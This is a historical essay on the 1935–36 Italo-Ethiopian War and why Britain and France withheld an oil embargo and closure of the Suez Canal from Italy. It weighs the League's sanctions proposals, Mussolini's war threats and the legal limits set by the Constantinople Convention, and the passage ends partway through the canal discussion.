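# Why oil sanctions and closure of the Suez Canal were withheld from Italy, 1935–1936

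## The war in Ethiopia and the sanctions the League imposed

The Second Italo-Ethiopian War began on 3 October 1935, when Italian troops invaded Ethiopia from the colony of Eritrea, and ended in May 1936, when Italy annexed the country. Both states belonged to the League of Nations, which had been set up after the First World War to keep the peace. About fifty League members responded to the invasion with economic sanctions. They stopped arming Italy, lending to it and buying its goods, and they stopped supplying it with rubber and several metals. However, they continued to sell it oil, and Britain, which kept a garrison in Egypt, did not close the Suez Canal to Italian ships. Observers at the time thought an oil embargo and closure of the canal were the measures most likely to hurt Italy, but Britain and France, the League's leading members, withheld both.

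Ethiopia, which most documents of the time call Abyssinia, had beaten an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and kept its independence. Italy still held Eritrea, on the Red Sea to the north, and Italian Somaliland, on the Indian Ocean to the south-east. The quarrel of 1935 started at Walwal, a group of wells in the borderland between Ethiopia and Italian Somaliland. In November 1934 a British and Ethiopian commission surveying grazing grounds with a strong Ethiopian escort found an Italian colonial force holding the wells. On 5 December the escort and the garrison fought, and about a hundred Ethiopians and a few dozen soldiers on the Italian side died. Ethiopia maintained that Walwal lay some hundred kilometres inside its frontier, while Italy claimed it as part of Somaliland. Nobody had ever marked the border on the ground. Both claims appear in the League report that Canada's Secretary of State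 for External Affairs reprinted in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936).

Italy demanded an apology, a salute to its flag and compensation. Ethiopia asked for arbitration under a treaty of 1928 and appealed to the League. On 3 September 1935 the arbitrators decided unanimously that neither government was to blame, according to the League of Nations' yearbook, *The League from Year to Year (1935)* (1936). By then the dispute over the wells hardly mattered, because Italy had spent the year shipping an army to its colonies. On 4 September Italy's representative announced that it would no longer treat Ethiopia as an equal in discussions. A League committee proposed that foreign specialists help run Ethiopia's police, finances and other services, while Britain and France offered to help with territorial adjustments. Ethiopia agreed to negotiate on that basis, but Italy refused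 and invaded eleven days later.

The fighting lasted seven months. Adwa fell within days, but the advance then slowed, and in November Benito Mussolini, Italy's dictator, replaced his commander. An Ethiopian counter-offensive in December halted the Italians for a time. Mussolini authorised mustard gas, which Italian aircraft dropped in breach of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. From February 1936 his army defeated the Ethiopian forces one after another, and organised resistance ended with the battle of Maychew on 31 March. Emperor Haile Selassie fled on 2 May, and three days later Italian troops entered the capital, Addis Ababa. The League considered oil sanctions during the first few months of the war, when an Italian victory was not yet obvious.

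### The sea route

Italy could reach neither colony by land. Its troopships sailed through the Suez Canal and down the Red Sea to Massawa, the port of Eritrea, or onward around the Horn of Africa to Somaliland. The only other sea route went past Gibraltar and around Africa. The colonies could supply a modern army with very little, so lorries, shells and fuel had to come by the same route as the troops.

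Italy's troop movements through the Suez Canal were public knowledge. Sir Samuel Hoare, the British Foreign Secretary, told the House of Commons on 22 July 1935 that about 75,000 Italian soldiers and 29,000 labourers had gone through the canal by 6 July, according to Hansard (1935), the record of parliamentary debates. Hansard also records a minister's answer on 19 December that roughly 250,000 troops had gone south from February to November and some 20,000 had returned. Italy owed dues of 10 gold francs a head, or about 2.5 million gold francs for the southbound soldiers alone.

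Italian troopships continued to pass through the Suez Canal after sanctions began. Eleven transports carrying 15,695 men passed southwards in one week around the end of January 1936, according to a cable from *The Times* of London in the New Zealand Herald's *The Suez Canal* (1936). In March the Italian government announced that it had 430,000 soldiers and 2.5 million tons of material in East Africa, according to the Manawatu Times' *Italian Forces in Africa* (1936). The government had reason to exaggerate these figures, and the total may include colonial troops who did not travel through the canal.

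The British figures are also rounded, and the minister who gave the December answer admitted that he had no detailed returns. Still, they show that a large part of the army was already in Africa when the sanctions took effect in mid-November. Closing the canal that autumn could not have kept the invaders out, but it could have stranded them by forcing their supplies to take a long detour.

### Article 16 and the finding against Italy

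The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, forbade members to go to war over a dispute until three months after arbitrators, a court or the League's Council had pronounced on it. If a member broke this rule, Article 16 bound the others to impose immediately "the severance of all trade or financial relations" and to end dealings between their citizens and those of the offender. The Council, the League's smaller governing body, had to recommend what armed forces members should contribute. Members also promised to support one another so that the cost of the measures would not fall too heavily on any one of them.

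Read literally, this meant a complete break at once, oil included. Governments had been backing away from the literal reading since 1921, when the Assembly of all League members adopted resolutions in favour of trying economic pressure first and avoiding war. The accompanying treaty amendments never came into force, which left the resolutions' legal standing in doubt. In 1935 the members "tacitly agreed to set aside any question of military operations", in the words of the League of Nations yearbook, without relying on the resolutions. This mattered for the canal because stopping Italian ships there would have needed at least the threat of force. The Constantinople Convention of 1888, which kept the canal open in peace and war, was a separate obstacle. None of the sanctions proposals that followed included closing the canal.

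On 7 October, soon after the invasion, a committee of Council members reported that Italy had "resorted to war in disregard of its covenants". Fourteen states on the Council accepted the finding, as did fifty of the fifty-four members present in the Assembly. Italy, Austria and Hungary dissented, and Albania, which was allied with Italy by treaty, spoke against sanctions.

The finding did not by itself start a common embargo, because it was the stated opinion of a number of governments, each of which then had to carry out Article 16 through its own laws. To coordinate their measures, they formed a Co-ordination Committee on 11 October, with places for all members except the two at war. The committee's decisions were called proposals, and a proposal took effect in a country only when the government there accepted it and issued the necessary orders. Canada, for example, banned arms exports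 to Italy by an order of 31 October and dealt with loans and other trade in another of 15 November.

A committee of more than fifty members was too big to draft lists of goods, so on its first day it created a smaller one. Pierre Laval, the French prime minister and foreign minister, wanted to call this the "Committee of Initiative". According to the minutes published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, the Argentine delegate said his country would rather not sit on a committee with that title, the Swiss delegate agreed, and Laval suggested "Little Committee" instead. Some governments that were ready to apply sanctions did not want to be seen starting them. The committee began with sixteen members and could add others. With Mexico and Portugal it became the Committee of Eighteen, which drew up and supervised the sanctions and later had to decide about oil.

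### Proposals I to IV

The Co-ordination Committee adopted four sanctions within nine days. The table shows how many governments had accepted each one, and how many had reported putting it into force, by the end of January 1936.

| Proposal | Adopted (1935) | What it banned | Accepted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11 October | Exports of arms, ammunition and implements of war to Italy and its colonies | 52 | 50 |
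| II | 14 October | Loans, bank credits and share issues for the Italian government or for any person or company in Italian territory | 52 | 48 |
| III | 19 October | Imports of all goods from Italy and its colonies, except gold and silver | 50 | 44 |
| IV | 19 October | Exports to Italy of transport animals, rubber, aluminium and bauxite, iron ore and scrap iron, tin, chromium, manganese, nickel, titanium, tungsten and vanadium | 51 | 47 |

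Proposal I also required members to lift any arms embargo against Ethiopia. A fifth proposal, on mutual support, asked members to buy from one another what they had formerly bought from Italy. On 2 November the Co-ordination Committee decided that Proposals I to IV would take effect on 18 November, forty-six days after the invasion began. Ethiopia's delegate, Tecle-Hawariate, had warned the Assembly in October that "any delay would diminish or even destroy the effectiveness" of the measures.

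Much of the pressure was financial. If Italy could neither borrow nor sell abroad, it would eventually run short of the foreign currency it needed for imports. This was a slow way to stop an army, and the exception for gold in Proposal III made it slower by letting Italy pay for imports from its reserves. Proposal IV was the only one of the four aimed directly at raw materials for the war, so its omissions matter most.

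### The rule that kept oil off the list

Proposal IV was limited to goods that Italy needed for the war and that League members were the main countries exporting. Rubber qualified easily, since almost all of it came from British Malaya, the Netherlands Indies and Ceylon. Nickel came from Canada and the French island of New Caledonia. An embargo by members on such goods would leave Italy with few other suppliers.

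Oil failed the second test because League members did not control the whole supply. The United States, a huge producer, had never joined the League. It had independently banned arms exports to both sides, but not oil exports. Germany had left the League, Brazil declined to make any commitment, and the League members Austria, Hungary and Albania refused to take part. On 2 November the French delegate, Robert Coulondre, told the Committee of Eighteen that oil, copper, iron and steel had been omitted because they were "not entirely controlled by States Members of the League", so an embargo on them would be ineffective. Coal was on the same reserve list of goods that the sanctioning states did not control.

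The Spanish delegate, Cantos, thought this was absurd because Spain had to stop selling Italy iron ore while any country could go on selling it finished steel. Italy would get all the metal it wanted, he argued, and only workers in Italian foundries would suffer. Coulondre conceded the logic but defended the ban because steel cost more than ore, so Italy would have to spend more of its foreign currency. This was a fair answer, but it rather weakened the rule. If a ban was worth having merely because it raised Italy's costs, complete control of the supply was not essential, and the same argument could have been made for an oil embargo.

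The rule was also applied more loosely than Coulondre suggested. He said oil was left out because League members did not *entirely* control its supply, but Proposal IV required only that members *mainly* supply a product. Iron ore was on the banned list even though the League of Nations yearbook lists the United States, a non-member, among its chief exporters. Trade figures are needed to determine how far oil fell short of the looser test.

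The Committee of Eighteen soon took up oil. On 6 November it adopted Proposal IVA, which accepted in principle a ban on oil, coal, iron and steel. The proposal left the starting date open, and the committee never set one.

### The people who decided

Stanley Baldwin became British prime minister in June 1935, four months before the invasion, and was still in office when the sanctions ended. Hoare was his Foreign Secretary until December 1935, when Anthony Eden, the minister for League affairs, succeeded him. Baldwin's government withheld oil sanctions and left the Suez Canal open, but it had also done the most to get sanctions started. In *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, a study of cabinet and Foreign Office papers opened in 1967, Smith credits Hoare's speech to the Assembly on 11 September with rallying the members and Eden with guiding the Committee of Eighteen. Smith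 thinks there would probably have been no sanctions at all without that lead.

In France, Laval held office until January 1936, when Pierre-Étienne Flandin took over as foreign minister. On 9 October 1935, the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, told the US delegation in Geneva that the United States was resolved to stay out of any war (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at Geneva*, 1935).

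Hoare and Laval were looking for a settlement while the sanctions were still being prepared. At the meeting of 2 November that fixed the starting date, Laval stressed both France's loyalty to the Covenant and its search for a friendly agreement. The American consul, Gilbert, reported in *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State* that the smaller states were anxious about the direction of British and French policy. They had some cause, since in December the two ministers agreed on a plan that would have given Italy part of northern Ethiopia, further land along the frontiers and exclusive economic rights across a large zone in the south. In return, Ethiopia would have received an outlet to the sea. News of the plan caused an outcry, Hoare resigned, and the British government dropped it.

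### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 1934 | Italian and Ethiopian forces clash at Walwal |
| 3 October 1935 | Italy invades Ethiopia |
| 7 October 1935 | Council members find that Italy has gone to war in breach of the Covenant |
| 11 October 1935 | League members form the Co-ordination Committee and the Committee of Eighteen |
| 6 November 1935 | The Committee of Eighteen adopts Proposal IVA |
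| 18 November 1935 | Proposals I to IV take effect |
| 8 December 1935 | Hoare and Laval agree on their peace plan |
| 12 February 1936 | The League's Committee of Experts reports on an oil embargo |
| 7 March 1936 | German troops enter the demilitarised Rhineland |
| 5 May 1936 | Italian troops enter Addis Ababa |
| 9 May 1936 | Mussolini announces the annexation of Ethiopia |
| 15 July 1936 | League members lift the sanctions |

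## The fear that Mussolini would answer with war

Hoare and Laval defended their caution by saying that harsher sanctions could start a war between Italy and the League powers. On 2 October 1935, the eve of the invasion, Mussolini told a crowd in Rome that Italy would meet economic sanctions with discipline and sacrifice, military sanctions with military measures, and acts of war with acts of war. The speech seemed to leave the League free to apply economic pressure, but Mussolini did not say which sanctions he counted as economic. Over the next four months, Italian officials and newspapers tried to show that an oil embargo was not one of them.

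### Three meanings of "act of war"

Calling a sanction an act of war can be a claim about its legal form. A government that forbids its own merchants to sell something is using a peacetime right, while a government that sends warships to stop other people's trade is using force. It can also be a claim about harm, that starving an army of fuel is as hostile as shelling it. Or it can be a prediction that the target will fight, whatever the sanction's legal status. Whether the measures open to the League in 1935 were acts of war depends on which of these is meant.

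| Measure | Legal form | Harm to the Italian campaign | Italian response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling arms | Refusal to trade | Small, because Italy made most of its own weapons | Protests |
| Ban on selling oil | Refusal to trade | Large if American companies also held back | Hints of war from November 1935 |
| Ban on carrying oil to Italy in members' tankers | Refusal to provide a service | Large if Italy could not find other ships | Probably the same as for oil |
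| Closure of the Suez Canal | Denial of passage, with at least a threat of force; legality disputed | Severe | War, as British and French ministers assumed |
| Naval blockade | Force against shipping, traditionally an act of war | Severe | War |

An oil embargo is legally the same kind of measure as the arms ban, because in both cases a government gives orders only to people under its own authority. *A Sanctions Crisis* (The Spectator, 1935) called the petrol ban "a perfectly peaceful step" and pointed out that, under the Covenant, Italy had already committed an act of war against every League member. A tanker ban that forbade British shipowners to carry oil to Italy would be a refusal of service, but a British cruiser that turned back an American tanker would be enforcing a blockade, even though Italy might lose exactly the same oil.

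If sanctions are ranked by the harm they would do to Italy, oil moves down the table towards the blockade. Oil fuelled Italy's aeroplanes, tanks and lorries and some of its troopships, and The Spectator's writer expected the campaign to collapse if League exporters stopped selling it and the United States gave reasonable help. But by this test, the more effective a sanction is, the stronger the case against it. Hugh Wilson, the American representative in Geneva, recalled being told repeatedly that sanctions must be such as "not to drive that nation to desperation", according to TWL Ethiopia's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6*. A government that followed this advice literally could impose only sanctions that Italy could tolerate.

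Judging a measure by the target's announced response is even worse, because it gives the target a veto. Threats are easy to make, and if the sanctioning governments let them decide whether a measure is warlike, the target can block any measure by threatening to fight over it. It will naturally start with the one it fears most. The *Spectator*'s writer used the word "veto" for what Mussolini was doing in November 1935. In December, French critics of Laval asked why, if threats had compelled the world to go on supplying Italy with oil, Mussolini should not conclude that more threats would remove the sanctions already in force. The Paris correspondent of *The Times* reported their question in a cable reprinted in *Violent Uproar*, an article in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers.

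Britain had a fleet at Alexandria and could not ignore how Italy might respond, even if sanctions were legally sound. It could, however, treat Mussolini's threat as evidence of what Italy might do and weigh it with Italy's interests, strength and past conduct. The threat would then be one part of a difficult estimate of risk and would not rule out sanctions by itself. The British and French governments may not have made that estimate carefully, since they had agreed on a broad rule before the war began.

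### The understanding of September 1935

On 11 September 1935 Hoare promised the League Assembly "steady collective resistance to all acts of unprovoked aggression". The speech caused a sensation, and a few days later Laval called it "an historic date in the League's annals", according to Papers Past's *France Upholds League*. But by Laval's account, the two men had met privately the day before the speech and agreed to leave out anything likely to lead to war with Italy.

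Laval disclosed this agreement in December, when he was defending the Hoare–Laval peace plan before an angry Chamber of Deputies. On the 17th, according to the American ambassador's summary for Washington, he told the deputies that even before the fighting began, France and Britain had agreed not to apply military sanctions or adopt any measure that might lead to a naval blockade (Straus, in *The Ambassador in France (Straus) to the Secretary of State*). On the 28th he said he had set aside "all that might have led to war", and this time he named the closing of the Suez Canal as well as military sanctions and a naval blockade. The wording comes from a slightly garbled press cable in Papers Past's *Laval Survives*, but the list is clear enough.

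Laval had a strong motive to make Britain share the blame, so he was not a neutral witness. In the first speech he claimed to have "rallied to the British thesis", and in the second he insisted that France had not been the one to turn down certain sanctions. Both remarks shifted responsibility to London. According to the cable in Papers Past, the *Daily Herald*, a Labour newspaper, took the first as proof that Baldwin's government had been leading France towards a betrayal of the League. But Hoare spoke in the Commons two days after the first speech and did not contradict Laval. He told the House that all the League's members appeared to be opposed to military action.

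Ruling out a blockade was not controversial in itself. Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, who moved the motion condemning the peace plan, agreed that nobody had asked the government for military sanctions (Hansard). The looser phrase in the understanding, about measures that *might lead to* war, mattered more. Military sanctions and blockade are fairly definite categories, but almost any measure might lead to war if the target says it will. Nobody seems to have ruled out oil sanctions in September, but the phrase would cover them if Italy threatened to respond with war.

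### Pressure by stages

The understanding fitted a theory of sanctions that went back to the League's resolutions of 1921. Members would start with measures too mild for the target to fight over, let them take effect while continuing to offer terms, and go further only if the offers failed. Laval said in his speech of 17 December that he wanted the League to consider new sanctions only after a fresh attempt at conciliation had failed. He hoped a settlement would avoid what he called rigid economic sanctions, "like oil, iron and coal".

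There was a decent case for starting with limited sanctions. Some fifty governments were attempting something they had never tried before, and a gentle start helped to keep them together. Baer (2009) observes in *Sanctions and Security* that League members thought limited sanctions had a fair prospect of success. Hoare maintained in December that economic pressure had so far not brought anyone "into the danger zone". By mid-January Italy's gold reserve had also fallen to half of what it had been fairly recently, and Eden thought this might restrain Mussolini more than an oil embargo would.

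Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, a study based on archives in Italy, Britain, Geneva and the United States, estimates that the boycott of Italian goods would have needed roughly a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency, but the war lasted only seven months. An oil embargo could have worked faster, so its timing mattered. Delay also gave Italy time to prepare, and by January British ministers believed that the Italians had enlarged their storage tanks and held enough oil for another six months.

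Imposing sanctions in stages also gave Mussolini more chances to bargain. If the League had adopted every sanction on one day, he would have had to accept the whole package or threaten war over it. Because the members moved one step at a time and announced the next step in advance, he could accept the measures he could bear and save his threats for the one he could not. This is roughly what happened in late 1935.

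### How Rome moved oil across the line

Italy first responded to Proposal IVA through diplomatic channels. The Committee of Eighteen was due to meet on 29 November 1935 to bring the oil ban into force. On 25 November Laval saw the Italian ambassador in Paris, Vittorio Cerruti, and then asked for and obtained a postponement. According to The Spectator, Italy hinted that Mussolini would treat a petrol sanction as an act of war. A week later the newspapers reported another conversation between the two men. According to a cable in Papers Past, Laval apparently told Cerruti that France could not avoid joining a common oil embargo, but that a postponement might be possible if Italy offered to halt its troops on a given line while negotiations continued.

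In January the Italian government tried to give the threat a legal basis. On the 12th its Foreign Office spokesman published an editorial, which the American ambassador in Rome cabled home (Long (1936), in *The Ambassador in Italy (Long) to the Secretary of State*). The spokesman was delighted that the US Senate seemed unwilling to restrict oil, and he warned the League's sanctions committee against acting alone. He wrote that an oil embargo "would extend sanctions from the economic to the military sphere". He argued that an arms embargo could pass as an application of neutrality, a principle older than the League and independent of it, but that oil restrictions would rest on League law alone and would therefore be openly hostile.

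This argument was clever but not very good. A neutral state may stop its merchants from selling oil to a belligerent, just as it may stop them from selling shells. The spokesman was describing a difference in motive, since an arms ban could be impartial while a League oil ban would be aimed at Italy. But the League's arms ban was also aimed at Italy, because Proposal I lifted the restrictions on arms for Ethiopia. Rome had protested against that one-sidedness earlier in the war. By January it had found that it could bear the arms bans, and it reserved its indignation for oil sanctions, which had not yet started.

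The editorial was also inconsistent. The spokesman boasted that Italy could meet all its needs "with or without oil sanctions", which makes it hard to see why sanctions would be warlike. He wrote that the embargo would make "a reconsideration of her positions necessary", without mentioning an attack. Reconsideration could mean war, but it could equally mean that Italy would leave the League or draw closer to Germany.

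A blunter version appeared in a Milan newspaper around the beginning of February. It argued that an oil embargo would "develop automatically into a blockade", and that a blockade would mean a European war of slaughter and vengeance. The Ashburton Guardian's *Menace to Peace* (1936) quoted these lines with alarm, since Mussolini was said to have written or inspired them. An embargo could indeed have created pressure for a blockade. If League members had stopped selling oil while the Americans carried on, Italy could still have bought oil, and members might have been tempted to stop the American ships. But this would not have happened automatically, because a blockade required a separate decision by the same governments that had ruled one out in September.

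Italian officials made the threat of war through ambassadors' hints, a spokesman's editorial and a newspaper article of uncertain authorship, all of which were easy to disown. Mussolini could therefore frighten foreign governments without committing himself to fight if they defied the threat.

### The argument for withholding oil

Laid out in steps, the argument against an oil embargo was this:

1. Mussolini would treat an oil embargo as an act of war.
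2. He would act on that view by attacking British forces.
3. The cost of such an attack to Britain would exceed the gain from the embargo.
4. Britain should therefore not help to impose one.

Hoare came closest to stating this fear in public when he explained his resignation to the Commons on 19 December 1935. He said that a turning point had come about a fortnight before, with the oil embargo. An embargo might force an end to the fighting if the countries outside the League took an effective part, but he said the situation had become more dangerous "just because of the effectiveness of the oil sanction". Reports had arrived from all sides that Italy would regard it "as a military sanction or an act involving war". He had gone to Paris to see Laval because the embargo was coming up in Geneva within five days, and he did not feel able to propose a delay unless peace negotiations had started.

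Attlee complained that the fear that stood out most in Hoare's speech was "the fear lest the League should be too successful". The criticism was fair, because on Hoare's reasoning the danger grew with the harm the embargo did, so a more effective embargo was harder to justify. This reasoning was not absurd, since a cornered government may well be more dangerous. But Hoare had promised the Assembly that Britain would help to stop a war, and his objection would apply to any sanction capable of doing so.

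### Whether Rome would have treated oil as an act of war

Hoare said the warnings came "from all sides", but he did not say from whom. *Why France Opposes Oil Sanctions*, a press forecast of his speech that survives in a poor scan on Papers Past, reported that he was expected to reveal a warning from Cerruti, Mussolini's ambassador. Laval had reportedly confronted Hoare with Cerruti's warning that oil sanctions would drive Mussolini to act, at a time when France could not quickly mobilise its navy. Hoare did not mention this in the speech. If the account was true, the most alarming warning reached London from Mussolini through Cerruti and then Laval, who wanted to keep Italy's friendship and was already looking for reasons to delay. Several governments may have passed on similar reports, but these could all have originated in Italy.

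Observers could easily read tension into Italian behaviour. In late November, Rome cancelled an order releasing 100,000 troops for farm work, and some blamed the strain over sanctions. *Italian Resentment* (1935), a report by the Wanganui Chronicle's London correspondent, gives a faltering campaign in Ethiopia as the more likely reason. That explanation was sensible, since Mussolini was replacing his commander the same week.

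There is plenty of evidence that the Italian government wanted other governments to believe an oil sanction would lead to war, but much less that Mussolini had decided to go to war over one. He may not have made up his mind, in which case his ambassadors could not have told anyone what he would do.

### The case for bluff

British officials feared what they called a "mad dog act", a sudden attack that Italy could not expect to gain from in the long run. Those who used the phrase already accepted that such an attack would be irrational, so their fear rested on Mussolini's temperament, and proof that Italy would lose could not fully dispel it. The evidence about his advisers and his plans is still valuable.

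Mussolini's admirals did not want to fight. *The Italian Naval High Command and the Mediterranean crisis, January‐October 1935* (2008) examines the navy's part in the war preparations and challenges the idea that the Italian navy and air force posed any serious threat to Britain's imperial defences. In early 1935 the naval staff was thinking about a future war with France and Yugoslavia. Mussolini's plans for Ethiopia forced it to prepare for the Royal Navy instead, with its building programmes unfinished and serious deficiencies throughout the fleet. Admiral Domenico Cavagnari, the naval chief of staff, repeatedly warned Mussolini that Italy would lose any war against Britain.

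Mussolini's plan for the conquest of Ethiopia assumed that Europe would stay at peace. In a directive of 30 December 1934 he called for the destruction of Ethiopia's forces and the total conquest of the country. He wanted this done quickly, before Germany could upset the peace that his coming agreement with France would secure. *Salvare le apparenze* (Carnevale, 2025), a study of Italian, British and French diplomatic documents, concludes that he meant to gain his empire with as little political damage as possible. From the spring of 1935 he publicly declared himself ready for anything, as in a speech to the Italian Senate on 14 May that hinted at a break with Britain and France, while he secretly kept seeking a diplomatic solution with both.

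Melchionni discusses Mussolini's instructions to his ambassador in Paris, which show that he was still seeking a European settlement after the invasion began, using Laval as a go-between with London. Historians disagree about what he would have accepted. Some think he wanted all of Ethiopia from the start, while Renzo De Felice, his best-known Italian biographer, argued that he turned to total conquest only after failing to overcome British resistance to a compromise. This disagreement matters less to the question of oil than it seems to, because on either view he was fighting a colonial war and hoping to avoid a European one.

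Mussolini had also put a very large army where Britain could trap it by closing the Suez Canal. A correspondent in Geneva had reported in September that Mussolini feared closure of the canal, which would cut his army off from its supplies, and that many well-informed people expected an ultimatum on the subject to bring him "to his knees" (the Ashburton Guardian's *Limited Sanctions Only*, 1935). If he had attacked the British fleet, few of Britain's peacetime reasons for leaving the canal open would still have applied, and Britain would probably have closed it.

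There were some signs that firmness unsettled the Italians. When Britain concentrated ships in the Mediterranean in September, a *Times* correspondent noticed that the Italian delegates in Geneva had become more nervous, according to a cable in Papers Past. This is weak evidence, since Italy invaded Ethiopia about a fortnight later anyway. But Mussolini did not attack the British fleet, and in 1938 he told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week, which suggests that he had not planned to fight over one.

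### The case for a real risk

Cavagnari had to repeat his warnings because Mussolini kept on with a policy that was making war with Britain more likely. The advice shows what the navy thought, but not that Mussolini would have listened to it in a crisis, since he had already ignored much of it.

Mussolini also didn't see Italy's interests as an admiral would. Carnevale quotes him as believing that a nation's strength in war determined its position, and thinks he needed a military victory in Ethiopia as well as the territory. Strang traces the invasion to a militarist and social Darwinist ideology, and includes the danger of an Italian attack on League members among the reasons no embargo followed. A ruler with these beliefs might have preferred a hopeless war to a humiliating retreat. An effective embargo would have forced him to choose between them publicly, probably within a few months.

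Italy could do damage, since its air force could reach Malta and its colony of Libya bordered Egypt. Laval told the Chamber on 28 December that the British government, worried by reports of Italian troop movements in Libya, had asked France whether it would help. Italy would also have had the advantage of surprise if it attacked. Hoare warned the Commons that Italy's forces were already mobilised and could strike "with appalling speed".

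The Italian secret service had a source inside the British embassy in Rome and read much of the embassy's confidential correspondence. It obtained a June 1935 report by a British government committee under Sir John Maffey, which found that Britain had no vital interest in Ethiopia that would oblige it to resist an Italian conquest. An Italian newspaper published the findings in February 1936. Mussolini therefore had good reason to think that Britain was reluctant to fight. The British fleet did have shortages, but it is less certain how much he learned about them.

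Laval told the Chamber that he had been frank enough to "keep Italy informed" of the Anglo-French conversations that followed Britain's request for help. He offered this as proof that he had warned Mussolini not to count on France, and he may well have meant it as a warning. But Mussolini may also have learned from it that Britain was asking for promises and had not yet got all the ones it wanted.

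Knowledge of this sort makes bluffing attractive, because threats work best against an opponent known to be anxious. It could also make a real attack more tempting, if Mussolini came to believe that Britain would rather settle than retaliate. The stolen documents are therefore better evidence that he expected his threats to succeed than that he was bluffing.

On balance, a deliberate Italian attack looks unlikely. Mussolini's army was exposed, his navy expected to lose, and he had left himself a way out of every threat he made. Even as he warned the Commons of an attack, Hoare described it as "improbable though it may be". The open question in December 1935 was whether an attack, however improbable, would be bad enough to justify giving up the embargo.

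### What an attack would have cost

An embargo was worth imposing if its chance of shortening the war, multiplied by the benefit of doing so, was greater than the added risk of an Italian attack, multiplied by the harm the attack would do. British ministers did not make this calculation, but it helps show what they disagreed about. Suppose that an attack would have been ten times as bad as ending the war in Ethiopia was good, and that an embargo had an even chance of ending it. The embargo would then be worth imposing only if it raised the risk of attack by less than five percentage points. On these assumptions, Mussolini would have had to be almost certainly bluffing, not just probably bluffing, to justify an embargo.

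British leaders did not fear defeat by Italy. Hoare told the Commons that Britain would retaliate against any attack "with full success". The naval worry was that even a beaten Italian fleet might sink ships that Britain needed in other parts of the world. According to Defence-in-Depth's *Italian influences on British imperial defence grand strategy 1935-43* (2017), planners preferred to gather such overwhelming strength in the Mediterranean that Italy would not attack, or would be beaten quickly and with few British losses if it did. Much of that strength was already in place by the time the League took up oil sanctions, which made an attack less likely and reduced the losses Britain could expect from one.

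Hoare put more stress on a political danger. He argued that if Italy attacked Britain and the other members did not fully support it, the League would almost inevitably dissolve. He complained that "not a ship, not a machine, not a man" had moved in any other member state. Laval replied nine days later that France had held staff talks with the British, which was true, but the talks did not involve moving any forces.

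Attlee thought that Hoare had discovered this danger rather late. He reminded the House that on 22 October Hoare had treated as inconceivable what he now called a terrible peril. The French Socialist leader Léon Blum admitted that a desperate Italy might attack the British fleet or the French coast, but he told the Chamber on 27 December that there would be no such risk if every country stood by the League instead of casting doubt on it (Papers Past). Blum was too confident, since solidarity cannot deter a leader who no longer weighs the consequences. But he had seen that the official reasoning was circular. Governments held back because others might not support them, and by holding back they gave the others reason for the same doubt.

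An Italian attack might also have destroyed the League, but so might a successful Italian conquest in defiance of fifty governments. Attlee warned in the same debate that rewarding the aggressor would destroy the League, and three weeks earlier The Spectator had said that its whole future depended on the petrol decision. Hoare counted only the danger of acting. If the League was likely to fail either way, its possible collapse was a weak reason to withhold oil sanctions.

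The decision probably depended on how much ministers valued stopping the war in Ethiopia. Strang finds that Britain's senior politicians, diplomats and officers wanted above all to avoid a war with Italy, and saw sanctions as a necessary evil that public opinion had forced on them. He judges that no nation would have risked war to defend Ethiopia. Even a small chance of an Italian attack was too much for people with these priorities, but the same evidence supported an embargo for anyone who thought Ethiopia's independence and the Covenant were worth some danger.

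### Eden's assessment in January 1936

Within a month of Hoare's resignation, his successor, Anthony Eden, had largely stopped believing that Mussolini would attack. On 17 January 1936 Eden told the Dominion representatives in London that Mussolini "would not now regard oil sanctions as an act of war", according to a secret account that John Dulanty, the Irish High Commissioner, sent to Dublin the same day (Dulanty, 1936, in *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)*). Eden and Sir Eric Drummond, the British ambassador in Rome, also strongly agreed that a mad dog act had become far less likely than it had been a few weeks before.

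This was only five days after the Italian spokesman's editorial about the military sphere, but Eden evidently gave more weight to other evidence. He thought that assurances from Turkey and other countries about a possible Italian attack had shocked the Italians. He also saw growing disillusionment in Italy and fairly open criticism of Mussolini. British experts had told him that the Italian army was in a poor position in Ethiopia, partly because its planners had miscalculated how many lorries it would need as it moved away from its bases. Italy might still have attacked, since discontent at home and trouble at the front can make a dictator reckless. But Drummond, who was in Rome and knew the regime well, drew the same conclusion as Eden.

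Dulanty's letter is good evidence of what Eden believed. Dulanty wrote it immediately, for his own government, and Eden had no obvious reason to play down the danger when speaking to countries that might have had to fight alongside Britain. Eden told the Dominions that the British cabinet hoped the Committee of Eighteen would order an inquiry into oil, and he may have wanted their support for it. But he was hardly pressing for the embargo itself. He reported a growing view in Britain, with which he had some sympathy, that oil sanctions might help Mussolini to "save his face", presumably by giving him someone to blame for a failed campaign.

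The timing was also favourable. The Ethiopian counter-offensive had not yet collapsed, Italy's gold reserves were running down, and Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, thought Mussolini would put up with an oil embargo. If fear of an Italian attack had been the only obstacle, this would have been the time to set a date for an embargo. Eden told the High Commissioners that the League should "get on or get out in regard to oil", and suggested a technical report that might take about three weeks.

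## The legal and practical case for and against closing the Suez Canal

British MPs were pressing for closure of the Suez Canal months before anyone in Geneva proposed an oil embargo. On 7 June 1935 Attlee told the Commons that control of the canal was the vital point, and that the government should warn Mussolini at once that Italy would lose access if it went to war. Sir Arnold Wilson, a Conservative who had written a history of the canal, called closure "the most complicated, the most dangerous, and, quite possibly, the most ineffective" of all sanctions (Hansard, 1935).

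The debate over closing the Suez Canal involved three separate questions: whether Britain had the legal right to close it, whether it had the power to do so, and how closure would be likely to affect the Italian army. Britain might have been able to close the canal but lacked the legal right, and even a lawful closure might have achieved little.

### What the Constantinople Convention required

Nine powers signed the Constantinople Convention on 29 October 1888: Britain, France, Italy, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Spain, the Netherlands and Turkey. The table summarises the articles that mattered in 1935, based on the copy of the *Convention respecting the Free Navigation of the Suez Maritime Canal* held by CVCE, an archive of European history.

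| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| I | The canal is open to merchant ships and warships of every flag, in war and peace, and nobody may blockade it |
| IV | Nobody may commit an act of war, or any act meant to obstruct navigation, in the canal or its ports |
| V | Countries at war may not load or land troops and munitions there, except after an accident |
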